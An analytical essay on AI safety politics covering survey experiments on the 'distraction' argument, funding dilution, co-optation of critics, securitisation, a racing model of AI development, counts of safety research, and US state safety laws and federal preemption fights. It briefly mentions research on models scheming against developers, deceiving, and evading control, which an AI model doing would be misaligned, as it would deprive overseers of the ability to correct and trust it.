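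The most direct test of the distraction argument is a set of three survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people online between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans for the first study, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

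Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. If the distraction argument is right about individuals, people who read headlines about extinction should give immediate harms lower ratings. The table shows how reading those headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, corrected for the many tests.

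| Rating | Study | Change | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
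| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines clearly made people more worried about existential harm. Of the six results on immediate harm, only the drop of 0.42 in the second study suggests distraction. That drop was just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in the third study rated every statement instead of one from each category, so the two studies are not exactly comparable and a small effect on perceived impact remains possible. But every group in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. The distraction argument looks wrong about how ordinary readers react to a few headlines.

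Hoes and Gilardi tell us much less about officials and funders. A survey respondent can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a ministry's only AI team can't spend the same months designing tests for loss of control and working on biased hiring software, however strongly its members feel about both. Officials also learn about AI over years from colleagues, advisers and lobbyists, so they may react differently from people who have just read five headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar view: the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

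A test of institutions would compare the budget, staff and meetings of one ministry or foundation before and after it took up extinction risk. The cases already described are mixed. Karnofsky, choosing priorities for a large funder, ranked job losses below catastrophe, though there is no sign that the money would otherwise have gone to displaced workers. Biden included both circles' concerns in his 2023 order.

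The same limits apply when the safety agenda is the one that may be pushed out. Polls showing that the public still fears losing control of AI would be poor evidence that anyone in government is working on the problem.

### New money for old work

Funding can change a field even when the funder shares the early advocates' goals. This mechanism has no founding text as famous as Schattschneider's, and people usually explain it through cases such as nanotechnology. Once governments began funding nanotechnology, researchers applied the name to existing chemistry and materials science.

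Suppose 100 researchers study how people could keep control of advanced AI, and a government agency offers to pay for 1,000 jobs in "AI safety". There aren't 1,000 specialists, and the agency has to spend its budget, so it defines the subject broadly. Nine hundred people arrive from neighbouring fields. Fifty of them start working on the control problem, while the other 850 keep making image recognition more accurate or chatbots more polite, and call this safety in their funding applications.

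The number of people working on the original problem has risen from 100 to 150, which is crowding in, but their share of the field has fallen from 100% to 15%, which is dilution. The early researchers are better off until the newcomers, now a large majority, start to fill the committees that review grants. If the agency later halves the budget and those committees protect the kind of work they know, the number of people working on the original problem could fall below the original 100.

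When researchers relabel existing work to attract funding, the new label spreads faster than people could have retrained, and the same researchers publish on the same methods with new keywords. Counting papers by vocabulary, as Roytburg and Miller do, can't detect this, because the vocabulary is what changes. Comparing each researcher's papers from before and after the funding would work better. Even so, some new labels are accurate. Some of the problems that Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed in 2016, such as systems failing in unfamiliar surroundings, were already subjects of ordinary machine-learning research, and someone who had worked on them for years could fairly claim to be doing safety.

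Relabelling existing work does little damage when a funder names a narrow problem, has people who already work on it judge the applications, and accepts that it may not spend all the money. It also displaces nothing when newcomers actually change what they work on.

### Hiring the critics

Organisations can deal with critics by giving them jobs. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick described how an organisation absorbs new people into its leadership to avert a threat to its stability, which he called co-optation. He studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency charged with raising living standards in a poor region of the American South. The TVA wanted local consent, and local farming interests, backed by the powerful Farm Bureau, could have obstructed it. So the agency brought agricultural leaders into its policymaking.

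The TVA got its local support, but in return the agricultural leaders won concessions and changed the agency's original programme. Co-option can thus work in both directions. Whether the newcomers change the organisation or it changes them depends largely on the support they keep outside it. The Farm Bureau had members and political connections whether or not the TVA listened to it. A safety researcher who joins an AI company has a reputation and some technical skill that the company needs, but the company pays their salary.

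*Desperately Seeking Selznick*, a later analysis of 500 public organisations over five years, found support for the idea that outside partners can bias an organisation's actions towards its more advantaged clients. If AI companies and ministries behave similarly, investors and large customers are more likely to influence them than hired critics are.

A critic who joins an AI company can gradually stop criticizing it in public, even if both act in good faith. The job brings valuable access to unreleased models and to the people who decide about them, but also confidentiality rules and loyalty to colleagues. The critic stops writing open letters, at first because internal persuasion seems more useful, and the company can cite the hire whenever someone asks about safety.

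Whether a company has co-opted its critics depends on whether its decisions change. Hiring them isn't enough to establish co-option, and neither is their silence. A company has probably co-opted its best-known critics if it hires them, their public criticism stops and its release dates stay the same. If it postpones a release because of what they find, they have gained some control over the company. Co-option is likely to fail when critics have a veto that managers can't override, or can resign without losing their income or their right to speak.

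### A threat to the nation

Securitisation changes what people think an issue is about. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they were less interested in whether something is a real threat than in how people come to treat it as a matter of survival. This can happen in military, environmental, economic, societal or political affairs.

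Securitisation begins when a speaker, usually someone with authority, declares that something valuable faces a threat to its existence. The speaker then asks for measures that normal politics would not permit, such as secrecy or emergency powers, and the audience accepts or refuses. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* describes this last step as the weak point of the original theory, which treats the audience as receptive and limits its role to little more than saying yes or no. The attempt can still fail at this step if nobody acts on the speaker's warning.

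Early safety advocates warned about threats to humanity's survival. A government can keep that urgency but apply it to the nation's survival instead. The danger is then that a rival will build powerful AI first, and caution, which was meant to reduce the danger, now seems to add to it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the resulting belief, that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, the "Regulation Sacrifice". Companies have encouraged this belief. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

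Abiri argues that this belief rests on three false assumptions. The first is that a technological lead will last, but the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The second is that rules slow innovation. The third is that a faster country is a safer one, but weaker oversight also makes it easier for enemies and terrorists to get dangerous tools. The argument about short leads is the strongest. The argument about innovation is weaker because much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation, and cleaner cars are not very similar to frontier models.

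Evidence of securitisation would include secret testing, decisions that bypass legislatures, and officials who treat national security as a sufficient reason. Removing rules is an odd case, since emergencies usually give a state more power over companies. Audiences sometimes reject security arguments. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation but did not enact it, even though supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China.

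Once two countries see each other this way, the process can reinforce itself. *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (Reddy, 2026) describes two loops. In the first, insecurity leads a government to subsidise AI, which attracts investment and produces better systems, which alarm the other side into doing the same. In the second, insecure states refuse binding commitments, so international agreements stay weak, nobody trusts them, and the insecurity remains. Public anger about visible harms counteracts this, but it comes late, and lobbying grows with investment. The account is a diagram without measurements, so it doesn't show how strong each loop is. Reddy allows that a sudden event can reverse the loops, and gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos model, whose ability to exploit software flaws on its own led governments to consider checks before deployment.

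### A race between two teams

Members of the early safety circle had already modelled part of this mathematically. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

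A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe and successful AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 1. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.3. B can beat that with a safety level just under 0.2, which gives it almost a 20% chance of success. B prefers this to an A win, which is worth nothing to B, so A has to cut its own precautions. To win, B must be more than 0.3 less safe than A. Once A has come down to 0.3, B would need a safety level below zero, which is impossible. A therefore wins with a safety level of 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 0.7.

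This agrees with the paper's general result. B has no reason to undercut A when its chance of success by undercutting, *s* − lead, is no better than what it gets by letting A win, *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = lead ÷ *e*, which here is 0.3 ÷ 1 = 0.3. If the formula gives more than 1, the leader is completely safe.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
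| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 or less | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both teams in this example fully understand the danger and want to avoid it, so more of the warnings that the movement spent twenty years issuing would not help. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging teams. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safer project that was close to success would have worked much like a merger.

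More competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. If each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1, every team knows all the others' capabilities and enmity is 1, the average probability of disaster is two-thirds with two teams and five-sixths with five. Knowledge of capabilities also raises the risk. If no team knows any capability, including its own, the average for two teams falls to one-half. This complicates proposals that AI companies should publish more about their progress, although the paper notes that secrecy can also damage trust.

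These results depend on strong assumptions. According to EA Forum's *AI race*, the model applies to any technology where the first team gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and can speed up by relaxing precautions. Either condition may fail for AI. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a page on the discussion site LessWrong, thought that developers might need some safety to make systems that work in the real world. If precautions slowed development half as much, A could choose 0.6 in the example and the probability of disaster would drop sharply, to 0.4. Full enmity is also an extreme assumption, since few governments would be indifferent between a rival's safe AI and a catastrophe that kills their own citizens. However, short leads would increase the risk in the model. If Abiri is right that a lead disappears within months, the last row of the table may be closer to reality than the first.

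The model has no regulator, and the same commenter suggested adding one. Suppose a law requires both teams to have a safety level of at least 0.5. B can no longer threaten to go lower, so A can choose a level just under 0.8 and still win, and the probability of disaster falls from 0.7 to just over 0.2. If the law binds only A, A's score can't rise above 0.3, B wins with a safety level just under 0.2, and the probability of disaster rises to just over 0.8. Someone who wants an international agreement could cite the first calculation, and someone who opposes a purely national law because a rival would overtake could cite the second. They disagree mostly about whether anyone can get the rival to accept the same minimum.

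## Has AI spending crowded out safety research?

Budgets and publication records can show whether crowding out has happened, so it is easier to check than most kinds of displacement. People who complain of it may mean that there is less safety research than before, that safety is a shrinking part of AI research, or that researchers now study whatever companies and governments can use. The available numbers show that safety research has not shrunk. They mostly contradict the claim that its share has fallen, and they give some support to the claim that its content has changed.

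### The money

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). Their latest plans for 2026, listed by company in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026), add up to as much as $740 billion. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much thirteen funders give to AI safety. By far the largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety, security and building the field, and much more since.

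| | 2025 | 2026 (planned or expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the four companies | $410 billion | up to $740 billion |
| Grants from the thirteen safety funders | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |
| Coefficient Giving's own figure | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Safety grants per $1,000 of capital spending | $1.40 | $2.50 |

The grant total is rough because it counts some money twice, when one funder gives through another, and the 2026 column includes targets that funders may miss. Two of the thirteen funders have no figure for 2025, which makes the growth look a little faster than it was. But even if the 2026 total is a quarter too high, safety grants grew faster than capital spending, though they are still about 400 times smaller.

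That ratio is weak evidence that AI spending has crowded out safety research. Capital spending pays for data centres, chips and other equipment, some of which has nothing to do with frontier models, and hardly any of that money would have gone to safety researchers if the companies had built less. It would be better to compare what AI companies spend on safety with what they spend on making models more capable, but they seldom publish how many safety staff they have or how much computing power those staff use. OpenAI was unusually specific in July 2023, when it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence, but it disbanded the team ten months later.

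Government safety institutes have small budgets by comparison. The British government gave the task force that became its AI Safety Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, and Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for 2024. The companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, started a joint fund for outside researchers in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. Manifund found no new grantees in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down.

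### Is there less safety research than before?

There is far more AI safety research than there used to be. *The state of global AI safety research*, by ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, estimated that researchers published about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022. The next edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, put the figure for 2018 to 2023 at about 45,000. Annual output roughly quadrupled over each period. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a narrower definition and found 9 safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 999 in 2026, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come.

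Some parts of the early AI safety circle shrank while the field grew. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new groups, gave $5–6 million a year until 2024. It recorded only $1.2 million in grants in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over the kinds of grants they made. A smaller successor has replaced it.

### Is safety a smaller part of AI research?

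The answer depends on what counts as safety and which papers make up the total. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Its figures for safety's share are the highest of the four counts in the table, and ETO's is the lowest.

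| Count | Papers covered | What counts as safety | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles in English, 2018–2023 | Broad, including robustness, explainability and bias | about 2% |
| *Whose Safety?* | Ten leading conferences, 2025 | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | 6.4% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Two leading conferences, 2026 | Similar | 8.3% |
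| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from eleven institutions, 2020 to March 2025 | Broad, including testing, bias and harm in everyday use | 16% for companies, 12% for universities |

Safety research's share rose steeply in both conference counts, from 0.5% in 2020 in one and from 0.3% in 2019 in the other. It rose fastest between 2023 and 2024 and kept rising through 2025, when governments were losing interest in the subject. But the share in ETO's data was about 2% in both editions, because AI research as a whole grew about as fast as safety research.

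The conference figures also bear on the argument that safety distracts from present harms. Safety's growth does not seem to have reduced the AI ethics circle's share of papers, which stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, while the circle's yearly output nearly quadrupled. *Whose Safety?* describes safety as overshadowing ethics, and safety did overtake ethics at these conferences in 2025, with 1,282 papers to 1,213. The figures do not measure how safety's growth affected the ethics circle's influence on policy.

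All these numbers depend on how someone sorted the papers. ETO's analysts labelled a sample of articles by hand, wrote rules based on keywords and other clues, and trained a classifier to reproduce the resulting labels across a huge archive. ETO's *How we define AI safety* defines the field as research on making AI systems do their job with minimal harmful side effects in real conditions. A paper on gender bias in a hiring tool can qualify, but most work on public policy doesn't. Research agendas ordinarily don't qualify either, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the early circle's best-known papers, might be excluded. ETO's 2% therefore overstates how much research concerns loss of control and omits some of the texts that made it a research subject.

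In both conference counts, a language model classified each paper from its title and abstract, using written definitions. *Whose Safety?* then ran a second check to remove papers that treated safety as a side issue, which cut the total by almost a third, from 3,172 to 2,182. The total therefore depends heavily on what counts as safety research. A model that reads only abstracts may also count work that has merely been relabelled as safety research. The counts leave out blog posts, reports and unpublished drafts, where a large part of safety research appears.

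Secrecy may distort the trend more than any of this. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. Suppose a company has 90 researchers improving its models and 10 working on safety, and each publishes one paper a year, so safety accounts for 10% of both researchers and papers. The company then hires 100 more people to improve its models and lets only one in ten of the 190 people now doing that work publish. Safety now accounts for 10 of 29 papers, or 34%, but only 5% of the researchers. Published papers can't rule out that something like this happened inside the largest AI companies.

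Worldwide totals also hide slow growth in the United States, the country with the most AI investment. According to ETO's country figures in *AI Safety*, American output of safety articles grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, while China's grew by 365% and India's, from a low base, by 1,481%. Crowding out could explain the slower American growth, but it could equally be that a mature research system grows more slowly than younger ones. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how fast all American AI research grew, counted the same way.

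### Has the content moved towards what companies can use?

*Whose Safety?* found that 72% of safety papers were about interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about keeping control of untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Over time the research shifted from understanding models to attacking and constraining language models. A company that sells a chatbot needs this later work whether or not it worries about extinction, because customers will try to trick the chatbot.

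The 1.3% figure exaggerates the neglect of catastrophic risk, though. Each paper was counted under only one main topic, so an interpretability paper that tries to detect deception may have been left out. Another 113 papers were on scalable oversight, one of the five problems that Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed in 2016. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which covered fewer but more recent conferences, put 101 of 2,328 papers, or 4.3%, in the same four categories.

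Companies' own papers focus more on the model itself. Strauss and colleagues found that they concentrated on alignment and testing before release. Only 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with high-risk subjects such as misinformation, persuasion, medicine and finance. The companies produced 8 papers on misinformation, while the universities produced 53. Companies have an obvious reason not to publish evidence that their products harm customers, but Strauss and colleagues also blame the influence of people worried about existential risk, who see the model as the source of danger and so study it in isolation. If they are right, the neglected work is mostly on the ethics circle's agenda, and the early safety agenda has done rather well inside the companies.

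Both explanations can be true because alignment research can serve both safety and commercial purposes. Training a model to follow instructions is a step towards keeping AI under human direction, and it also helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products successful. The early agenda is most likely to be crowded out where research serves safety but not products, such as research on when a company should refuse to build a model at all.

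Companies also influence what other researchers read. In the same study, the companies' generative AI papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities'. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) looked at about 49,800 papers from ten conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another. These data end in the year ChatGPT was released, so the AI boom that followed cannot have caused the pattern.

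*Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared papers that companies and universities wrote together with purely academic ones at two top conferences, and found minimal differences in content. This is evidence against the idea that a company co-author steers a paper towards commercial needs. It is weaker evidence against company influence on the field as a whole, because if companies had already set the field's topics, purely academic papers would reflect their interests too.

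Outsiders influenced safety research even before the companies became so rich. *Whose Safety?* summarises a 2023 study in which Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared beliefs about catastrophic risk, shared methods and overlapping sources of money. This community grew up mainly outside universities. Ahmed and colleagues point out that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who is defining it. Early donors also shaped the field's topics, and a change in topics since then may partly reflect those donors' reduced influence.

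OpenAI seems to use the word "safety" more broadly than it once did. Wilfley and colleagues counted 57 uses of "alignment" in the company's 2022 web articles and 64 of "safe" and its variants. By 2024, "alignment" was only about one-seventeenth as common as "safe" and its variants. Unlike the totals, this ratio doesn't depend on how much the company published. OpenAI also changed the label on its article *Planning for AGI and beyond* from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety". These changes fit dilution, since by 2024 OpenAI was also writing about topics such as child safety, but they could also simply mean that a company with a mass-market product has more kinds of safety to write about.

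### What the boom has given safety research

Some safety research was impossible without powerful models. Nobody could usefully test whether a language model would scheme against its developers until models could plan. Papers on scheming, monitoring and dangerous capabilities went from almost none to a small but regular presence at the main conferences. Researchers also need computing power to study powerful models. According to Manifund, Nvidia promised in October 2026 to provide computing time worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

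Safety organisations now get far larger grants than they did ten years ago. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research group led by Geoffrey Irving, nearly as much as it committed to the whole field in 2024. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy models. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that another research group raised more than $30 million in a year. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, pays people up to $200,000 to switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity.

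Most of the growth in papers, however, comes from people outside this circle. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found a dedicated safety organisation or funder behind 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019, but only 150 of the 954 it could check in 2026. The circle's output rose thirtyfold while its share of safety papers fell from more than half to about 16%. Whether this is crowding in or dilution depends on whether the other 804 papers would help anyone keep control of an advanced system, which is very hard to judge from an abstract. The study considered scoring papers for relevance to existential risk but dropped the idea because language models did it badly and even human judgements could conflict.

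Some AI safety funders also own stakes in AI companies. When Anthropic announced its first funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, who is Coefficient Giving's main donor with Cari Tuna, Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss funder now called Macroscopic. All four back organisations on Manifund's list. The list also includes the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund expects the foundation to give about $250 million for AI safety in 2026. In June the foundation said it was finalising grants, but by November it had not published a list of them.

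More money may come from AI company employees. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects many safety-minded employees of frontier AI companies to become very rich when those companies go public. He is mainly concerned with political donations, but Coefficient Giving is also preparing research groups for a possible wave of new money, though it warns that the size and timing are unclear. Safety groups have counted on such money before. In 2022 the Future Fund, financed by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, suddenly became one of their largest donors, then collapsed with the exchange that November.

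### Can researchers depend on the firms they study?

Critics reply that this money makes the field dependent on the companies it is supposed to check. A researcher whose salary comes from Anthropic shares has a reason to go easy on Anthropic, and so does one who hopes its employees will fund the next project. Even the British AI institute's alignment research fund, worth over £27 million, has Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among its backers.

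Some funders give up money to avoid conflicts of interest. The Astralis Foundation, which funds safety work in Europe and Asia, refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees. By default, Coefficient Giving gives its shares in AI companies to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in the policies its grantees promote. Other foundations pay for work that AI companies have little reason to sponsor. Sears, who directs the MacArthur Foundation's technology programme, describes grants for research that looks beyond the "arms race" between the United States and China.

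A stake in an AI company doesn't always make a donor reluctant to support restrictions on AI. Tallinn has invested in Anthropic, but his stated priorities include speed limits, liability laws, off-switches and committees with the power to veto AI projects, all of which could cost the company money. His Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $35 million in 2025 and expects to distribute about $64 million from its main 2026 round. A rich founder can risk annoying a company he has invested in, but an employee of a small research group that depends on one-year grants is in a weaker position.

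Safety researchers may find it harder to escape dependence on AI companies' data than on their money. The companies can see how millions of people use their models and what goes wrong, while outsiders work from press reports, limited sets of published conversations and their own experiments. Strauss and colleagues note that academics who partner with a company often need its approval before publishing. They propose that companies give accredited researchers and auditors access to privacy-protected logs, with legal protection for both sides, much as American banks must report suspicious transactions but can't be sued for reporting in good faith. Even a university with ample independent funding would need this kind of access to study how models behave in use.

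Money that comes from AI shares will also tend to disappear when those shares fall. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the firms in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value on 30 October 2026, partly because of worries about the companies' spending. Safety groups that hire based on promised shares would have to cut back in a long slump, even if the models already in use were as dangerous as before.

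### Crowding out or uneven growth?

Safety research could have grown more slowly than the rest of AI without losing anything. If the boom has left it with less than it would otherwise have had, the most plausible cause is competition for researchers. Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages grantees to raise salaries to compete for the best candidates. If a group's budget triples while the pay needed to hire a good researcher doubles, it can employ only 50% more people. The group would still grow, but the wages AI companies offer would make it grow more slowly than its budget.

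A shortage of people is also normal in any field that grows faster than it can train newcomers, so vacancies alone don't show that AI spending crowded out safety research. Better evidence would come from career records showing what everyone who published a safety paper in 2020 was working on in 2026. If many had moved to making models more capable and gave pay or computing power as their reason, companies had drawn them away. If nearly all had stayed in safety while newcomers filled the other jobs, growth was merely uneven. Safety groups' records of rejected job offers would help identify graduates who never entered the field.

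A long fall in AI investment would be a stricter test. If high wages have been keeping people out of safety research, non-profits with secure budgets should find it easier to hire when companies lay people off, and their output should rise. If the boom has mainly been supporting safety research, its output should fall along with the donors' wealth. AI companies could answer much of the question without a crash by publishing each year, using the same definitions, how many researchers and how much computing power they devote to safety.

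## Has industry's political money defeated safety laws?

The AI industry's money has also reached politics, where much smaller sums can matter. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections (White, 2026, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend about that much on capital investment every hour of the year.

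By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring companies to manage catastrophic risks from frontier models. A few states had passed such laws, so their bills are the best place to look for the effects of industry pressure.

### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

California nearly enacted a strict safety law in 2024. SB 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an independent auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million of damage.

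OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, recounts that Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Rogelberg attributes the veto to worries that the bill was too broad and would stifle innovation. In his veto message, Newsom also objected on safety grounds. He wrote that because the bill selected models by size and cost, it could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security.

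Neither of today's two big networks of AI super PACs existed at the time, so election spending on their scale can't explain the veto. Lobbying or the AI industry's importance to California's economy might explain it. Newsom may also have vetoed the bill for the reasons he gave.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and they put most weight on transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that approach, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It dropped the outside audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on dangerous releases. It kept incident reports, whistleblower protections and the written safety plan, which large developers must publish and follow. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, which was the early advocates' main fear.

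New York's RAISE Act changed in much the same way. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on dangerous releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought most of it into line with SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Models costing over $100 million to train | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers that spent over $100 million on training | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
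| Ban on unreasonably dangerous releases | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine (first violation, then repeats) | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Both states gave up the power to block a model's release. Under either law, a company that follows its own published plan can release almost any model, because the company decides what the plan allows. The laws still make it harder to hide an accident or quietly abandon a promise, which is more than the voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 achieved.

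It is hard to tell how much of this weakening was due to industry pressure. Newsom's academics had recommended disclosure, and a company that operates in both states has an ordinary reason to want matching rules. The sponsors themselves don't think the laws are enough. In September 2026, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) used *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* to call on frontier companies to negotiate a common pace of development that outsiders could verify, a restraint that none of the sponsors' laws imposes. The signers included Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, as well as Wiener and the sponsors of a similar law in Illinois.

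### Attempts to override the states

Much of the industry wants preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) summarises the industry's argument that fifty different sets of rules would slow development and help China.

The first big attempt to block state AI regulation was a ten-year moratorium, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed. Meanwhile, Build American AI, the advocacy arm of an industry super PAC, announced a $10 million campaign for a federal framework that would override stricter state laws, according to Gizmodo.

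President Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the White House had other ways to apply pressure. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that early in 2026 the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill.

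In 2026, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had opposed licensing frontier models two years earlier, presented a compromise draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. Leicht describes it as a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI, with better enforcement and more money for the federal body that tests models. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development.

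Prominent safety groups rejected the draft because of that exchange. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that linked preemption to school shootings and didn't discuss the draft's safety provisions. So some of the political money spent against a federal safety bill came from safety advocates. Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks it would probably have failed anyway.

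On 16 October 2026 Politico published Anthropic's own confidential AI safety bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). They objected that outside evaluators would need no licence, which could let a company pick a lenient one. They also objected that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That standard suits cases where someone is about to use a model in an attack, but loss of control might not look imminent until it was too late to go to court. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, a part that Anthropic said was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

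None of these attempts had produced a federal law overriding state laws by early December 2026. The industry had so far failed to win preemption, its clearest demand, despite its political spending.

### The donors

Companies can also influence legislators between elections, by lobbying them. Barrientos's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms* cites figures from the campaign group Issue One showing that OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on lobbying. They lobby on many subjects, including chip exports and privacy, so only part of that money can have gone into fighting safety laws. Lobbying also works partly by argument. During 2024, several technology companies told members of Congress that strict rules would hand America's lead to China, and some members who had sounded alarmed about frontier models a year earlier became noticeably more sceptical.

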